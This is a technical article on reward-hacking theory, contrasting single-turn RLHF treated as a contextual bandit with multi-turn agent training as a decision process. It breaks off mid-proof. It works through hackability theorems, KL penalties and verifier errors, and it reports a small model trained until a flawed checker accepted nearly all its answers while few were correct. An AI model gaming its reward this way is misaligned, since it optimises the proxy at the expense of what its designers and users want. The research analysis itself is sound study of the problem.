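# Reward-hacking theorems and language-model training as a contextual bandit or a sequential decision problem

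## Single-turn and multi-turn training as decision problems

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its behaviour a score, called the reward, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Designers can rarely write down a reward that captures everything they want, so they optimise an imperfect stand-in, the proxy reward. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward goes up while the true reward, which measures what the designers want, goes down. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

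Researchers have proved theorems about when reward hacking can happen and what prevents it, usually for Markov decision processes, in which each action changes the situation the system faces next. The best-known way of training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is simpler because the model writes one answer, receives a score and moves on to an unrelated question. Some theorems still apply in this simpler setting, while others lose most of their content. Developers now also train models to hold conversations and use software, where each action again affects what the model faces next.

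### One reply or a whole case

In single-turn training, a customer-support model for an online shop might receive a question about returning a kettle and write a reply. A second model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, scores the reply, and the episode ends. The next question comes from a different customer, and the reply about the kettle has no effect on it.

In multi-turn training, the model handles the whole case. It asks for the order number, and the customer may give the right one, give the wrong one, or lose patience and leave. The model looks up the order and issues a refund, which changes the database. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) is a test of this form for airline and retail support. A language model plays the customer, and the agent can read or change the database only through tool calls. The reward comes at the end and depends on the state of the database and the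 agent's messages.

### States, actions and visits

A Markov decision process (MDP) can describe both kinds of training. It consists of:

- a set of states $s$, the situations that can arise;
- a set of actions $a$;
- a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$, also known as the dynamics, which gives the probability of each next state after each action;
- a distribution over starting states;
- a reward $R(s,a)$;
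- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward once for every step that it lies in the future.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on the route that led there. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the discounted reward that it collects on average:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

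The value of a state is the same sum counted from that state onward. A state's value can differ from its immediate reward. For example, having the customer's order number earns no reward by itself, but it has value because it makes a correct refund possible.

Most of the theorems rest on a second way of writing the return. Count how often a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, discounting later visits:

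$$F^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big], \qquad J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} F^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

The second equation adds the same rewards as the first, but groups them by state and action instead of by time. Skalse and colleagues call $F^\pi$ the visit counts. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, multiply these counts by $1-\gamma$ so that they sum to one, and call the result the occupancy measure, $\mu_\pi$. They rescale the return by the same factor, which does not change how policies are ranked.

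Return is therefore a sum of rewards weighted by visits, so it is linear in the occupancy measure. It is generally not linear in the policy. Suppose the model opens a case by asking for the order number with probability $p$, the customer supplies it 80% of the time, and the model then issues a refund with probability $q$. The discounted visit count for "refund, with the order number in hand" is $\gamma \times p \times 0.8 \times q$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $p = q = 0.5$, this is 0.18. Raising $p$ and $q$ to 1 doubles each of them but quadruples the visits, to 0.72, because early choices multiply the effect of later ones. The product also includes the customer's 80% response rate, which the model does not control.

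### Single-turn RLHF as a contextual bandit

A contextual bandit is an MDP with discount factor zero. Every term of the return after the first disappears, and the dynamics disappear with them. Write $x$ for the starting state, $y$ for the action and $\rho$ for the distribution of starting states. Setting $\gamma = 0$ in the definition of the occupancy measure leaves

$$\mu_\pi(x,y) = \rho(x)\,\pi(y \mid x).$$

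The policy can change how often an action follows a given context, but it does not affect which contexts occur. The customer's 80% no longer appears in the formula. The return is now linear in the policy itself, and for the same reason a penalty on the policy's actions is the same here as a penalty on its occupancy measure.

Single-turn RLHF can be treated as a contextual bandit in which the context is the prompt, the action is the entire completion and the reward is the reward model's score. This view goes back at least to InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described its training environment as "a bandit environment" that presents a random customer prompt, receives a response, produces a reward and ends the episode. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists the absence of state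 transitions among the main differences from ordinary reinforcement learning, since the completion does not determine the next prompt.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same training as an MDP with a horizon of one step and a discount factor of 1, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues use $\gamma = 0$. Both conventions give the same return because there is only one reward.

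Whether the problem is sequential depends on whether the model's output can change what it sees later in the episode, regardless of how long the prompt is. For example, if a prompt contains twenty turns of an earlier conversation taken from a dataset, and the episode ends with the model's next reply, the training is still a bandit problem.

The reward model's score is a proxy for human preferences. For InstructGPT, hired labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the team trained the reward model so that the difference between two scores matched the log-odds of a person preferring one response to the other. Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In a cross-validation test, reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group with about 70% accuracy. A policy strongly optimized for such a score will produce some responses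 whose scores are wrong.

Trainers therefore usually hold the model close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The standard objective, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, present it (with a different letter for the coefficient), is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

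The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over completions drawn from the trained policy, of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two policies agree, and infinite if the trained policy gives positive probability to any completion that has probability zero under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference.

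If the policy can be any distribution over completions, the optimal policy $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is exactly proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model finds two completions equally likely, and one scores a point higher than the other. The optimal policy writes the higher-scoring one about 7 times as often with $\beta = 0.5$, and about 22,000 times as often with $\beta = 0.1$. If the extra point was a reward-model error, the penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ does very little to limit its effect. The penalty also makes the objective nonlinear in the policy, because expected reward is linear but the KL term is not. A theorem that relies on linearity therefore applies only to the expected-reward term.

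Writing a single completion can also be treated as a sequence of decisions, one per token (a word or piece of a word). *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) formulates this as a token-level MDP in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The reward model's score arrives only with the token that ends the completion. This is a real MDP, and some training algorithms exploit it by estimating a value for each partial completion. But the transitions are deterministic and known to the trainer, so the probability of reaching any partial text is the product of the model's own token probabilities, with no outside influence such as a customer or a database. The KL penalty also splits into per-token terms, because the log-probability of a completion is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Lambert notes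 that implementations nearly always set the discount to 1 across tokens, since the score belongs to the completion as a whole. The token-level view can change how well an algorithm learns, but it adds no outside dynamics, so the problem is still equivalent to a bandit when the question is what a policy can bring about.

### Many turns

Outside dynamics appear once somebody or something responds between the model's actions. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, give a formulation that covers customers and tools alike. Let $x_t$ be whatever arrives from outside before the model's turn $t$, and $a_t$ the model's complete message or tool call on that turn. The state is the full history,

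$$s_t = (x_1, a_1, x_2, a_2, \dots, x_t),$$

and the next input is a random draw, $x_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$. Appending it, together with the model's action, to the history gives the next state. An episode may end when a new input arrives, for instance because the customer has left or the problem is solved. The reward can depend on the history, the action and the reply that follows. In the authors' main example it is zero until an outcome such as a purchase or a resolved issue.

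The history serves as the state because the model cannot see the true state. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) splits the hidden state of a *τ-bench* task into a snapshot of the database and the customer's situation, which includes who they are, what they have revealed and how far the dialogue has got. Database calls have deterministic results, but the customer's replies are random because the simulator samples them, and each reply may disclose more of what the customer wants. This makes the task a partially observable MDP. Treating the whole history as the state turns it into an ordinary MDP, since the probability of the next input given that history is well defined even though the true state is hidden.

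When the state is the full conversation history, it grows with every message, so no state occurs twice within an episode. Two conversations that differ by one word remain in different states however they continue. There are far too many states to list, and theorems that assume a finite set of states apply literally only if the number and length of messages are capped.

Zhang and colleagues draw the boundary slightly differently, between text, which they treat as leaving the environment unchanged, and structured actions such as tool calls, which can change it. This distinction suits a model writing notes to itself but not customer support, where a curt message can end the conversation just as a cancelled order can. Messages to people therefore count here as actions that can change the environment.

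### What "known dynamics" means

Theorems on reward hacking often fix the environment without assuming that the agent knows how it behaves, such as how customers will respond. Skalse and colleagues define an "MDP without reward", which has states, actions, a transition function, a starting distribution and a discount factor. They then add two different rewards and ask whether the two ever rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. The transition function is the same for both rewards, and the comparison doesn't depend on whether the agent knows it, estimates it or has no idea of it. Skalse and colleagues also assume nothing about the path that the optimiser takes from one policy to another.

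So there is no conflict when Jiang and colleagues call the dynamics of a conversation unknown, because they mean unknown to the trainer, who has to learn about customers from logged conversations. Not knowing the dynamics makes a good policy harder to find, but it does not change which occupancy measures are attainable or their values under the proxy and true rewards.

Fixing the dynamics does two jobs in the proofs. It gives each policy a single occupancy measure, so that proxy return and true return are two weighted sums with the same weights. It also lets the authors write every reward as a function of state and action alone. If a reward depends on the next state $s'$ as well, they average over what follows:

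$$R(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,R(s,a,s').$$

Suppose a scoring rule gives one point when a customer sends the order number. If 80% of customers comply with a request for it, the request has an expected score of 0.8. If customers become less patient and only half comply, the expected score falls to 0.5 under the same rule.

Real training can violate the assumption, because the transition function changes when a language model plays the customer in training and people take over in deployment. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measures how the behaviour of human and simulated users differs on 165 *τ-bench* tasks. A theorem that compares two rewards under one transition function does not account for this difference. The bandit has a smaller version of the problem, because users' prompts may differ from those in the training set.

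### Four questions for each theorem

**What are the dynamics?** A proof may rely on actions changing later states, or it may only use the fact that return is a weighted sum. If it only uses the weighted sum, it should carry over to the bandit with little change. A proof may also need a particular structure, such as a state from which the agent cannot go back to earlier states. It then applies to a support case or a coding session only if that setting has the same structure.

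Reward-hacking results can depend on which policies are allowed. A result about the set of all policies, including stochastic ones, can fail for a finite set of deterministic policies. A language model is a stochastic policy when it samples its tokens and a deterministic one when it always takes the most likely token. Some proofs also distinguish policies that use only the current state from policies that remember the past, but the two are the same when the state is the full history. The KL penalty restricts policies more softly, by lowering the training objective for those far from the reference model.

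A reward model in single-turn RLHF scores a completion given its prompt. In one retail task, by contrast, Yao and colleagues count the agent as successful if its only change to the database is the correct return of one item and its messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". This check covers the final outcome and almost nothing about the customer's experience along the way. A single-turn reward could also depend on later events, such as whether the customer wrote in again. The reward would then depend on the environment's dynamics even though the model acts only once.

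**Is reward bounded?** A *τ-bench* reward is 0 or 1. If no single reward exceeds $M$ in size, no return exceeds $M/(1-\gamma)$, or $10M$ at $\gamma = 0.9$. A reward model's score has no designed ceiling. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons between responses determine only differences in reward, so even the score's zero point is a convention. Without a bound, a few completions with enormous mistaken scores can dominate the average. How well the KL penalty protects against this depends on how rare such completions are under the reference policy.

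## Every imperfect proxy reward can be hacked (Skalse and colleagues, 2022)

Skalse and colleagues ask when a designer can rule out reward hacking. For two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ in the same environment, they compare the returns $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ of every policy $\pi$ in a given set.

- The two rewards are *hackable* if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with $J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi')$ and $J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$. Otherwise they are *unhackable*.
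- A reward is *trivial* if every policy in the set earns the same return.
- Two rewards are *equivalent* if they put the policies in the same order, ties included.

A proxy reward $R_1$ is hackable with respect to the true reward $R_2$ if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. A change that raises one return and leaves the other unchanged doesn't count. A trivial proxy is therefore unhackable, but it gives every policy the same return, so there is nothing to optimise. An equivalent proxy is unhackable because it ranks policies in the same order as the true reward. Designers would like something in between, a simpler reward that leaves out detail but never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies.

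Some imperfect proxies seem unhackable at first. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any of three rooms, each truly worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot has to settle on a fixed set of rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Rounding the rooms' values can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy of 1 per room is unhackable, but if the last room is worth 3, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the first two rooms above cleaning only the third.

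None of the safe cases is still safe if the robot may act at random. For example, with the proxy that ignores the kitchen, cleaning the attic and kitchen has a true return of 2 and a proxy return of 1. Cleaning the attic and bedroom three days out of four, and nothing on the fourth, averages 1.5 on both. Switching to the second policy therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

### Mixing the best and worst policies

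The general proof is short if the agent may toss a coin at the start of each episode to decide which policy to follow. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial. Then some policy $\pi^\star$ is best under both, namely one with the highest $J_2$ among the policies with the highest $J_1$. Any policy with a higher $J_2$ than $\pi^\star$ would have a lower $J_1$, and those two policies would make the rewards hackable. By the same reasoning, some policy $\pi_\perp$ is worst under both.

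Let $\pi_\lambda$ be the policy that plays $\pi^\star$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_\perp$ otherwise. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, both of its returns rise linearly from the lowest possible value to the highest. For any policy $\pi$, there is exactly one $\alpha$ with $J_1(\pi_\alpha) = J_1(\pi)$ and exactly one $\beta$ with $J_2(\pi_\beta) = J_2(\pi)$. If $\alpha < \beta$, a mixture with $\lambda$ halfway between them earns more than $\pi$ under $R_1$ and less under $R_2$, which contradicts unhackability. The case $\alpha > \beta$ gives the same contradiction, so $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy. Each policy's return is therefore the same fraction of the way from lowest to highest under both rewards, so the rewards are equivalent.

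This argument covers policies that can remember the result of the coin flip. A policy that looks only at the current state generally cannot imitate the mixture. In a long hallway, a fair mixture of "always go left" and "always go right" picks a direction once and keeps to it, whereas a policy that averages their action probabilities chooses again at each step and moves back and forth. Skalse and colleagues therefore needed a harder proof for memoryless policies. They do not discuss language-model agents whose state is the full history, but the short proof is enough for multi-turn training of such agents. The agent can pick a direction at random on the first step and read its choice from the history afterwards.

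### Any policy set with an open set inside it

Theorem 1 applies not only to the set of all policies but to any set of policies that contains an *open* set. A set of policies is open if every sufficiently small change to a member's action probabilities, in any combination, gives another policy in the set. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable on a set that contains an open set, they must be equivalent on it.

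The proof works with the visit counts $F^\pi$. If a policy takes every action with positive probability, its visit counts determine it, because dividing $F^\pi(s,a)$ by the total count for state $s$ recovers $\pi(a \mid s)$. Skalse and colleagues use this to show that an open set of policies corresponds to an open set of visit counts, a region with some volume. Returns are linear in the visit counts, so through any point of the region, the visit counts with the same $J_1$ form a flat slice, and so do those with the same $J_2$. If the two slices differ, some nearby point has a higher return under one reward and a lower return under the other, so the rewards are hackable. If the slices coincide, linearity extends the agreement from this small region to the whole policy set.

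Skalse and colleagues note that the theorem makes no assumptions about the transition function. They do assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that every state is reachable.

Theorem 1 still applies if we exclude bad policies on the grounds that a competent optimiser would not end up with them, because the policies whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best contain an open set for every $\varepsilon > 0$. The theorem also applies to the "nearly deterministic" policies, which in each state give some action a probability of at least $\delta$, because these contain an open set for any $\delta$ below 1. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later blog post by one of the authors, adds the case of policies sufficiently close to a given base policy, which is roughly the set that a KL penalty steers training towards.

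### One prompt and three completions

In the contextual bandit, visit counts are linear in the policy. Mixing two policies is therefore the same as averaging their probabilities, so the coin-tossing proof applies directly to ordinary policies, without the geometry. The assumption that every state is reachable becomes the assumption that every prompt has some chance of coming up. Skalse and colleagues do not write out this special case, but their conclusion is just as strong in it.

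A small example, also not from the paper, has one prompt and three completions. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and their proxy rewards are 0, 2 and 3. The proxy ranks the completions correctly but overrates the middle one.

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Always the worst completion | 0 | 0 |
| Always the middle completion | 1 | 2 |
| Worst and best, half the time each | 1.5 | 1.5 |
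| Always the best completion | 3 | 3 |

Moving from the even mix to "always the middle" raises the proxy return from 1.5 to 2 and lowers the true return from 1.5 to 1, so the rewards are hackable.

A small change to any policy that gives all three completions nonzero probability can have the same effect. For example, moving half a percentage point of probability from the worst completion and half a point from the best to the middle one raises the proxy return by 0.005 and lowers the true return by 0.005. Keeping the policy near a reference model limits the loss but never removes it.

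The proxy can also misorder good policies. Suppose one policy writes the best completion 98% of the time and the worst 2%, and another writes the best 96% of the time and the middle one 4%. The first earns 2.94 under both rewards. The second earns 2.96 under the proxy and 2.92 under the true reward. Both policies are nearly optimal and nearly deterministic, but the proxy ranks the second higher even though its true reward is slightly lower, by 0.02.

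A proxy can't be hacked if it orders all policies as the true reward does. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards order all policies alike exactly when some combination of three kinds of change turns one into the other. The first multiplies the reward by a positive constant. The second, *potential shaping*, adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, for some function $\Phi$ of the state. The third shifts reward between possible next states while keeping the average for each action unchanged.

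Their setting has a positive discount factor, but the mixing proof gives the bandit version directly:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = c\,r(x,y) + b(x), \qquad c > 0.$$

Here $r$ is the true reward and $\tilde r$ is the proxy. The proxy can safely add a different constant $b(x)$ for each prompt, because the policy does not choose the prompt. But the scale $c$ must be the same for all prompts, which is hard for a reward model to achieve.

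We can treat the cleaning robot example as a bandit with three equally common prompts, where a good reply has a true reward of 1 on the first prompt, 1.5 on the second and 3 on the third. A proxy that gives 1 to any good reply ranks the completions to each prompt correctly. But it gives a higher score to a model that does well on only the first two prompts than to one that does well on only the third, while the true reward ranks these models in the opposite order.

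### What a correct ranking achieves

So a proxy can be hackable even if its ranking is correct, in the bandit or elsewhere. But in the bandit without a KL penalty, a proxy that ranks the completions to each prompt correctly has the same optimum as the true reward, however distorted its scores are. This is because the best policy gives each prompt its highest-scoring completion, and the choice for one prompt does not affect the choice for another. In the three-completion example, optimising either reward far enough leads to always choosing the best completion.

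A KL penalty weakens this guarantee because the optimal policy then depends on the sizes of the scores. If the reference model writes the three completions equally often and $\beta = 1$, optimising the true reward with the penalty gives a true return of about 2.65. Optimising the proxy with the same penalty gives about 2.38, because the overrated middle completion has 26% of the probability instead of 11%. Both are well above the reference model's 1.33.

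Once rewards add up over several steps, a correct ranking at each step no longer secures even the unpenalised optimum. Suppose an agent can take one of two paths. The first has true rewards of 1 and then 1, and the second has 0 and then 3. A proxy that scores every 1 as a 2, and leaves 0 and 3 alone, still ranks the individual rewards correctly. With no discounting, the totals are:

| Path | True total | Proxy total |
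|---|---|---|
| 1, then 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0, then 3 | 3 | 3 |

With a discount factor $\gamma$, the true totals for the two paths are $1 + \gamma$ and $3\gamma$, so the second path is better when $\gamma > 1/2$. The proxy totals are $2 + 2\gamma$ and $3\gamma$, so the first path has the higher proxy total at every discount factor. The best path under the proxy is therefore the wrong one when $\gamma > 1/2$ and the right one when $\gamma < 1/2$, which includes the bandit case, $\gamma = 0$.

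Rewarding only the final outcome does not fully fix this, because users and tools respond unpredictably. Suppose a cautious opening always leads to an outcome worth 1, while a bolder one leads to an outcome worth 3 half the time and 0 otherwise. The bold opening is truly better, averaging 1.5 to the cautious one's 1, but the same proxy scores the cautious one higher, 2 to 1.5. The bold opening has the same returns as the even mix in the bandit example, and the cautious one has the same returns as "always the middle". In the bandit, the optimiser could eliminate the mix by always writing the best completion, but here it can't, because the randomness comes from the customer. The problem requires at least three levels of outcome, so a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure avoids it, provided the check for success is accurate.

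Skalse and Abate give the general condition for one reward to keep the optimal policies of another. There must be a function $\psi$ of the state such that, for every action,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi(s')\big] \le \psi(s),$$

with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under $R_1$. With $\gamma = 0$ the term for the next state vanishes, and the condition only requires that the same completions come top for each prompt. With $\gamma > 0$ it depends on where each action leads. A designer could check a bandit proxy one prompt at a time, but the multi-turn check requires knowing how users and tools respond.

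### Finite sets of policies

A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, and a finite set contains no open set, so the impossibility result for open sets does not apply to them. Skalse and colleagues prove the opposite for finite sets in their Theorem 2. If a finite set of policies includes at least two with different visit counts, then for any reward $R_1$ there is a non-trivial $R_2$ that is unhackable with respect to $R_1$ and not equivalent to it.

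The proof gradually changes $R_1$ into $-R_1$, which reverses every comparison between policies. A comparison must pass through a tie before it reverses, and the reward at the first tie serves as $R_2$. If the model in the three-completion example must always write the same completion, it has only three possible policies. As the middle score rises from its true value of 1, the order of these policies stays the same until the score reaches 3, where the middle completion ties with the best. Above 3, those two switch order and the rewards are hackable.

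The theorem as published is slightly wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which is mainly about agents that plan with mistaken dynamics, showed that the visit counts must also not be collinear (all on one straight line). The policies "always the worst", "even mix" and "always the best" are collinear. Moving from any of them to a later one in this list therefore changes the return by a positive multiple of the return of "always the best" minus that of "always the worst". If this difference has the same sign under both rewards, they are equivalent, and if it has opposite signs, they are hackable. If it is zero under either reward, that reward is trivial. The promised $R_2$ therefore does not exist for these policies. Two points always lie on a line, so the original statement fails for every set of exactly two policies. The corrected theorem keeps the original proof, and the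 extra condition is easy to meet.

Dynamics affect which orderings of policies a reward can produce, though not whether an unhackable proxy exists in these cases. Skalse and colleagues worked through an environment with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.5, where the action determines the next state. Its four deterministic policies have 24 possible strict orderings, and rewards can produce 12 of them. Setting the discount to zero turns the environment into a bandit with two prompts and reduces the number to 8, because the gain from changing the action in one state no longer depends on the action in the other.

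Theorem 2 gives designers little practical help because it guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, not that a learned reward model will be one. The blog post attributes the existence of such proxies to small perturbations that leave a reward almost the same on the given policies, and calls the result "unlikely to be very helpful in practice".

One common kind of proxy is an automatic check that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. With one prompt and a model that always gives the same answer, the check is unhackable because it never scores a wrong answer above a correct one. Adding a second prompt makes it hackable. A model that gets wrong answers accepted on both prompts then scores higher than a model that answers one correctly and fails the check on the other, even though the second model has more correct answers.

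### Policies that a network can represent

Theorem 1 requires a model that can adjust the probability of every completion to every prompt independently, except that the probabilities must sum to one. No language model can do this. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, which allows $8 \times 10^{15}$ three-token completions to a single prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in its main network, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). A model with that vocabulary and parameter count would have 5,000 three-token completions per parameter for a single prompt, and longer completions and other prompts would add more.

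Training such a network moves its policy along a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all policies. A smooth surface of this kind contains no open set, just as a smooth curve cannot fill a square. Even for a single next token, the model cannot produce every distribution over its vocabulary, because, as *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) explains, its last layer computes the probabilities of all tokens from a much shorter list of numbers.

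Some training runs use a surface with very few dimensions. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model with 8 billion parameters while changing only 13 numbers. The model reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The 13 numbers occupy 26 bytes, so training could choose among at most $2^{208}$ policies. Strictly speaking, this run therefore falls under Theorem 2, not Theorem 1.

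That doesn't make hacking impossible. The *local inversion lemma* in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is more useful here. Suppose a small change to a policy in some direction raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. Then a short step in that direction and a short step in the opposite direction give two policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. The proof treats both returns as approximately linear near the starting policy. The paper states the lemma for open sets of policies, but the same proof works for a network's parameters if both returns vary smoothly with them.

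Let $\tilde g$ and $g$ be the gradients of the proxy return and the true return with respect to the trained parameters. Each gradient points in the direction in which its return rises fastest. Provided that neither is zero, consider a small step in the direction

$$v = \frac{\tilde g}{\|\tilde g\|} - \frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

If $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients, the proxy return rises at the rate $\|\tilde g\|(1 - \cos\phi)$ and the true return falls at the rate $\|g\|(1 - \cos\phi)$. The rewards are therefore hackable whenever $\phi$ is not zero. There is no reason to expect an imperfect proxy's gradient to point in exactly the same direction as the true gradient in 13 dimensions, especially throughout training, although it is possible.

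An imperfect proxy can be unhackable if training can change only one parameter. If that parameter controls how often the model writes the best completion instead of the worst, the true and proxy returns in the three-completion example are always equal, and no hack exists. Adding a second parameter that controls the middle completion makes hacking possible again. Whether a proxy can be hacked therefore depends on what training can change as well as on the two rewards.

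Shared parameters also undermine the result about rankings, which assumed that the model could give every prompt its best completion. In the earlier example, good replies to the three prompts are worth 1, 1.5 and 3. Suppose the network can learn to answer either the first two prompts well or the third, but not all three. A proxy that gives 1 to every good reply still ranks the replies within each prompt perfectly, but it is highest when the network answers the first two well, while the true reward is highest when the network answers the third well.

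### Hackable proxies and hacked policies

Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict", partly because it is symmetric. A proxy counts as hackable even if the only behaviour it misjudges has a low proxy return and a very high true return, although training on the proxy would be unlikely to find such behaviour. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They worry more about simple behaviours of this kind, which can appear early in training. A designer might see both rewards rise at first and come to trust the proxy, but then the true reward might fall as optimisation continues.

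The definition also doesn't account for the size of a loss, so the 0.02 lost between two nearly optimal policies counts the same as a collapse. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting only losses above some threshold, or weighting pairs of policies by how likely training is to encounter them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes Laidlaw and colleagues' definition as less strict. Under that definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising a correlated proxy leaves the true return below that of the reference policy.

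Any misalignment makes a proxy hackable, but a hackable proxy need not lead to a hacked policy. A step along the direction $v$ above would lower the true return, but gradient training steps along $\tilde g$ instead. The true return then changes at the rate $g \cdot \tilde g$, so a small gradient step lowers it only if the two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart at that point.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this happens for a contextual bandit with an automatic check that accepts all correct responses and some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the probability that the check accepts a response and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The probability of a correct response is $p(1-q)$. They model training as a continuous climb along the exact gradient of $p$, and write $\dot p$ and $\dot q$ for the rates of change. Training passes through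 two policies that show reward hacking if and only if, at some moment,

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p.$$

The right-hand side is the correctness gained as the check accepts more responses, and the left-hand side is the correctness lost as a larger share of the accepted responses are wrong. When the check accepts 60% of responses and half of those are wrong, correctness falls if the wrong share rises by more than about 0.8 percentage points for each extra point of acceptance.

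In simulations, Moya and colleagues varied the share of accepted responses that were wrong at the start of training. When it was 10%, acceptance and correctness both improved. When it was 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and when it was 50%, correctness fell throughout. The proxy was hackable in all three cases, but training started from a different point in each.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The check looked only at the last two digits, and every prompt included a hint with those two right and earlier digits wrong. The model was first trained on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% wrong responses that would pass the check, and 40% wrong responses that would fail it. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were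 correct. The hint made the shortcut unusually easy to find, so this result can't be used to estimate how often the same thing happens in ordinary training. It shows that a model can lose nearly all of its accuracy even in single-turn training, where its actions don't affect any later states.

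## Objectives that leave something out (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020)

Skalse and colleagues' definition counts any loss of true reward, however small, as hacking. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) asked when the loss can grow without limit. They studied proxies that leave out some of the things the designer cares about.

### Attributes that share a budget

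The model describes the world by a list of numbers, $s = (s_1,\dots,s_L)$. Each number measures an attribute that the principal, the person for whom the agent works, would like to increase. The other ingredients are:

- a true utility $U(s)$, which rises with every attribute;
- a constraint $C(s) \le 0$ that represents limited resources, where $C$ also rises with every attribute;
- a lowest possible value $b_i$ for each attribute;
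- a proxy utility $\tilde U$, which rises with some attributes and ignores the rest.

The agent changes the state gradually, without breaking the constraint, until the proxy approaches its highest attainable value. If the state converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute, and raise the proxy.

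Here is an example that is not from the paper. A shop's support system has 100 minutes of computing time a day to divide between answering customers ($a$ minutes) and checking refunds for fraud ($c$ minutes). True utility is $\ln a + \ln c$, so both activities have diminishing returns. The proxy rewards only answering customers.

| Answering (proxy) | Checking | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (start) | 80 | 7.38 |
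| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

True utility rises until answering and checking get equal time, falls back to its starting value when answering takes 80 minutes, and keeps falling after that. Each further tenfold cut in checking time lowers true utility by about 2.3, although the proxy rises by less each time.

### When the loss has no floor

The main theorem gives a condition for unlimited loss. For every utility level $u$, the set of states with $C(s) \le 0$ and utility of at least $u$ must be compact when the lower limits $b_i$ are ignored. This means that the set includes its boundary and that every attribute is bounded above and below within it. If this condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy, any omitted attribute and any $u$, optimisation eventually pushes utility to $u$ or below, provided that the omitted attribute's lower limit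 is low enough.

The support system meets the condition because keeping utility at or above $u$ requires at least $e^u/100$ minutes on each activity, so neither can shrink indefinitely. The theorem requires a utility defined for all real numbers, so strictly the attributes are $\ln a$ and $\ln c$. The agent can push utility below zero only if it can cut checking to about 0.01 minutes.

The proof has three steps:

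1. Because the set is compact, one of the states with utility of at least $u$ has the highest proxy value. Call it $s^*$.
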